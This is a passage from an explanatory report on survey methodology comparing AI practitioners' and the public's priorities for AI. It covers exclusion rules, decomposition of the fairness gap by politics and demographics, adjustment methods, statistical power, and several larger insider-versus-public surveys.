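The exclusions are unlikely to have created the whole gap in ratings. For that to happen, the excluded members of the public would have had to rate the values about 0.8 points lower than those who stayed, with no similar difference among practitioners. Such a large difference seems implausible among people answering sincerely.

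Failure rates also depend on the panel and the type of check. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, only 12 of 838 members of the public failed the attention check. Loakman and Lin had the opposite imbalance, keeping 76 of 102 practitioners (75%) and 212 of 234 members of the public (91%). They removed self-described practitioners who rated their own general or technical knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5. This rule can remove modest practitioners while keeping overconfident ones.

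Giving groups different answer options can have a similar effect. PyTorchKR reports that US adults in the Anthropic study could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of adults chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. The published 39% who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may therefore be only 31% to 34% of all adults surveyed. In this case, including the "don't know" answers would widen the gap with staff, 91% of whom expected it.

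Researchers should give both groups the same checks and answer options, and keep recruiting until enough people pass to fill the quotas. They should also publish the main results with and without the excluded respondents.

### How the 2022 groups differed

The table compares the 2022 practitioners with the public sample. The correlations cover all three samples, including the crowdworkers. A positive correlation means the characteristic was more common or higher among practitioners than among everyone else.

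| Characteristic | Practitioners | Public | Correlation with being a practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Not given | Not given | .33 |
| Familiarity with machine learning | Not given | Not given | .23 |
| Liberal | 52% | 26% | .20 |
| Experience of discrimination | Not given | Not given | .14 |
| Age | Not given | Not given | −.14 |
| Women | 40% | 52% | −.14 |
| Black | 2.2% | 15% | −.11 |

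Oddly, practitioners differ from other respondents more in their education than in their familiarity with machine learning. Many other respondents may have overestimated their knowledge, or some practitioners may do work only loosely related to AI.

A characteristic can explain a gap between groups only if the groups differ on it and it is linked to the answers. The groups differ clearly in education, but education did not significantly predict the rating of any of the seven values in the regressions. The gender imbalance is modest, but gender is linked to all seven ratings.

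Jakesch and colleagues estimate that the low numbers of women and Black people among practitioners explain about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings. Their published coefficients give the same figure:

- Women rated the values 0.045 higher than men on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The practitioner sample had 12 percentage points fewer women, and 0.12 × 0.045 = 0.0054.
- Black respondents rated them 0.042 higher than white respondents. The practitioner sample had 12.8 points fewer, and 0.128 × 0.042 = 0.0054.
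- Together these make 0.011. The gap that remained after adjustment was 0.062, so the two characteristics account for 0.011 of about 0.073, or 15%.

Hiring more women and Black researchers would therefore close only a small part of the gap in ratings, even if the new hires answered as women and Black people in the survey did on average. It is uncertain whether they would, because Moreira and colleagues found that the views of women and people of colour among AI influencers often differed from those of the same groups in the public.

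### How much of the fairness gap is politics

Politics explains about 27% of practitioners' "different evaluation of fairness", according to Jakesch and colleagues. This estimate can also be written as a product of two gaps:

part due to politics = (difference in the share of liberals) × (difference in picking fairness between liberals and conservatives)

Liberals were 10% more likely than conservatives to pick fairness among their top five values, presumably meaning 10 percentage points. Multiplying those 10 points by 0.26 gives 2.6 points. If that is 27% of the gap, practitioners picked fairness about 10 points more often than the public, and politics doesn't account for about 7 of those points.

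The 27% might instead come from the conflict between fairness and performance, where liberals were 15.5 points more likely to choose fairness. In that case, politics would explain 4 points of a gap of about 15. The 27% cannot refer to the ratings, because practitioners rated fairness lower than the public did, while liberals rated it higher than conservatives did. The practitioners' politics therefore made that gap look smaller.

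Economists call this kind of calculation an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. It depends on several assumptions, and the 2022 data give reasons to doubt some of them.

One assumption is that the additional liberals among practitioners replace conservatives. The 26-point difference compares liberals with everyone else, including moderates, while the 10-point difference compares them only with conservatives. If the additional liberals replace moderates instead, and moderates pick fairness at a rate halfway between those of liberals and conservatives, politics explains only half as much.

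The calculation also assumes that politics has the same link to fairness in both groups. If liberal and conservative practitioners differed by 15 points instead of 10, politics could account for 0.26 × 15 = 3.9 points. Both answers are valid, depending on whether the researcher uses the political differences among practitioners or among the public.

Liberal respondents were also younger and more educated than others, so some of the 10 points may instead be due to age or education. If researchers calculate a separate share of the gap for each characteristic, they may count the same part twice, so they cannot add the shares together.

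The arithmetic also does not establish causation. Working among liberal colleagues may make people more liberal, and if so, part of the share attributed to politics is an effect of the profession.

Finally, the estimate that politics explains about 27% of the gap is much less precise than it looks. With 140 practitioners, a gap of 10 points has a margin of error of about nine points. If the true gap were 19 points, politics would explain 14% of it, and if it were only 1 point, politics would explain more than all of it.

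### Adjusting the comparison

Researchers usually adjust for differences in education, gender and politics between practitioners and the public with regression, matching or weighting. The choice of method matters less than whether they want to know what practitioners think as a group, with their existing backgrounds and politics, or how the profession affects people's views.

An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. It uses the real proportions of liberals (52% of practitioners and 26% of the public) but made-up figures for how many people pick fairness.

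| | Public | Practitioners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals who pick fairness | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Others who pick fairness | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

The same data then produce four different gaps between practitioners and the public.

| Method | Overall gap | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10.2 points | How do practitioners differ from the public? |
| Matching each practitioner with a member of the public, or weighting the public to have practitioners' politics | 7.6 points | How do practitioners differ from people with similar politics? |
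| Weighting practitioners to have the public's politics | 6.3 points | How would practitioners differ if their profession were as politically mixed as the public? |
| Regression with the same gap for everyone | 7.3 points | What is the average gap within political groups, counting most heavily the groups with the most data? |

A regulator who asks whether the people building AI share the public's priorities needs the unadjusted gap between the two groups. Practitioners make decisions with the politics and education they have, so a gap adjusted for those differences would describe a workforce that doesn't exist. For this question, weighting is useful only for making each sample represent its own population.

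The unadjusted gap between practitioners and the public includes differences that existed before the practitioners started working in AI, so it doesn't measure how working in AI changes what people want from it. To estimate that effect, researchers should adjust for characteristics that people mostly had beforehand, such as gender, age and education, but not for consequences of the job. The 2022 regressions control for familiarity with machine learning, which is partly a result of working in AI, so they may remove part of the effect of the profession. This probably made little difference, because familiarity had no significant link to any of the ratings.

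Regression uses everybody's answers, but it can hide a lack of comparable people. Only about three of the 140 practitioners (2.2%) were Black. The model still produces an adjusted gap between practitioners and the public because it assumes that the gap is the same for every racial group.

**Matching** makes this problem visible because some practitioners will have no good match. If 15% of the 516 people in the public sample had a postgraduate degree, and education, gender and politics were unrelated, the sample would include only about ten liberal men with such a degree. Researchers would have to reuse those ten, accept worse matches or leave practitioners out, and leaving practitioners out changes whom the result describes.

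Weighting can give a few people a lot of influence. To match the public's 15%, the three Black practitioners would each count as almost seven people, and together they would provide 15% of the result. If researchers weighted practitioners on race, gender and politics together, and these traits were unrelated to each other, the 140 practitioners would give only about as much precision as 59 equally weighted ones.

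None of these methods can correct for characteristics that the survey did not measure. People who choose to work on AI may always have been more interested in technology or more comfortable with risk. A third comparison group would help, such as software engineers who do not work on AI. If they answered like practitioners, the gap would probably come from technical work in general or from the kind of person who chooses it. Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between members of the public who worked in other areas of technology and those who did not, but only about 64 people did such work, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

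### How small a difference the survey could detect

At the usual 80% power, the smallest detectable difference between two groups, in standard deviations, is approximately

d = 2.80 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

for a two-sided test at the 5% level, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 140 practitioners and 516 members of the public,

d = 2.80 × √(1/140 + 1/516) ≈ 0.27

In the 2022 ratings, 0.27 standard deviations is about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale, or a quarter of a step on the original five-point scale. The adjusted fairness gap was 0.057. If the true gap were that size, it would be significant in only about 70% of surveys like this one. For the top-five task, the smallest detectable difference is about 13 percentage points. The 10-point fairness gap implied by the politics estimate would be significant only about half the time.

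Recruiting more of the public would hardly help, as the table shows.

| Practitioners | Public | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 59 (140 after weighting) | 516 | 0.38 |
| 140 | 516 | 0.27 |
| 140 | 10,000 | 0.24 |
| 280 | 516 | 0.21 |
| 350 | 1,000 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.13 |

Doubling the number of practitioners improves the survey more than adding nearly 9,500 members of the public. Adjustment also makes the estimates somewhat less precise, because practitioner status overlaps with education and politics. Jakesch and colleagues report that this kind of overlap increased the variance of their estimates by less than half. The adjusted figure for their survey is therefore at most about 0.33.

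These calculations assume random samples. A larger open call on social media would reduce random error but attract the same kind of people, so any selection bias could remain.

### Larger surveys of opinions and forecasts

Newer surveys have compared much larger groups of insiders with the public. The smallest detectable differences below again assume simple random samples, so the true minimums are somewhat larger.

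| Study | Insiders | Public | Smallest detectable difference | A main result (insiders against public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2024 data | 1,013 conference authors and speakers | 5,410 US adults from a random panel | 0.10 | More concerned than excited about AI: 15% against 51% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 data | 582 AI researchers | 825 US adults chosen by quotas | 0.15 | Want governments to regulate AI with subjective experience now: 41% against 66% |
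| Loakman and Lin, 2025 data | 76 practitioners | 212 volunteers | 0.37 | See AI's current impact on society as negative: 46% against 83% |
| Sacher and colleagues, August 2026 data | 1,334 Anthropic staff | 10,980 US adults from an opt-in panel | 0.08 | Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030: 91% against 39% |

The share of US adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since. It was 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

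Most of these headline figures are not adjusted for education or politics. This probably matters little for the largest gaps. If every Anthropic employee had a degree, compared with a third of US adults, and graduates were 20 percentage points more likely to expect a Nobel-level discovery, education would explain about 13 points of the 52-point gap. An effect of that size could explain all of a smaller gap.

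The Anthropic study measured expectations about what AI will be able to do. Sacher and colleagues found that staff and US adults made very different forecasts. In both groups, though, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Staff also reported more benefit from AI at work. Of the staff, 59% said that a task took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who used AI in their jobs. None of these results shows whether staff would put safety or privacy first.

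Two groups can also make the same forecast but want different things, so similar forecasts are poor evidence of similar preferences. In the study by Dreksler and colleagues, researchers and the public gave the same median year, 2050, for an even chance that an AI system would have subjective experience. Yet 41% of the public and only 17% of researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build such a system. Even support for a ban is not a value priority, since it also depends on how dangerous people think the technology is and how much they trust governments to control it.

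Anthropic (2026) came somewhat closer to measuring priorities in a separate survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Respondents ranked their top three hopes for AI, and 48% included curing diseases such as cancer, compared with 36% for helping people with disabilities. These hopes are goals for AI, not properties such as fairness or privacy, and the survey covered only the public. Asking practitioners the same question would show whether they share these hopes.
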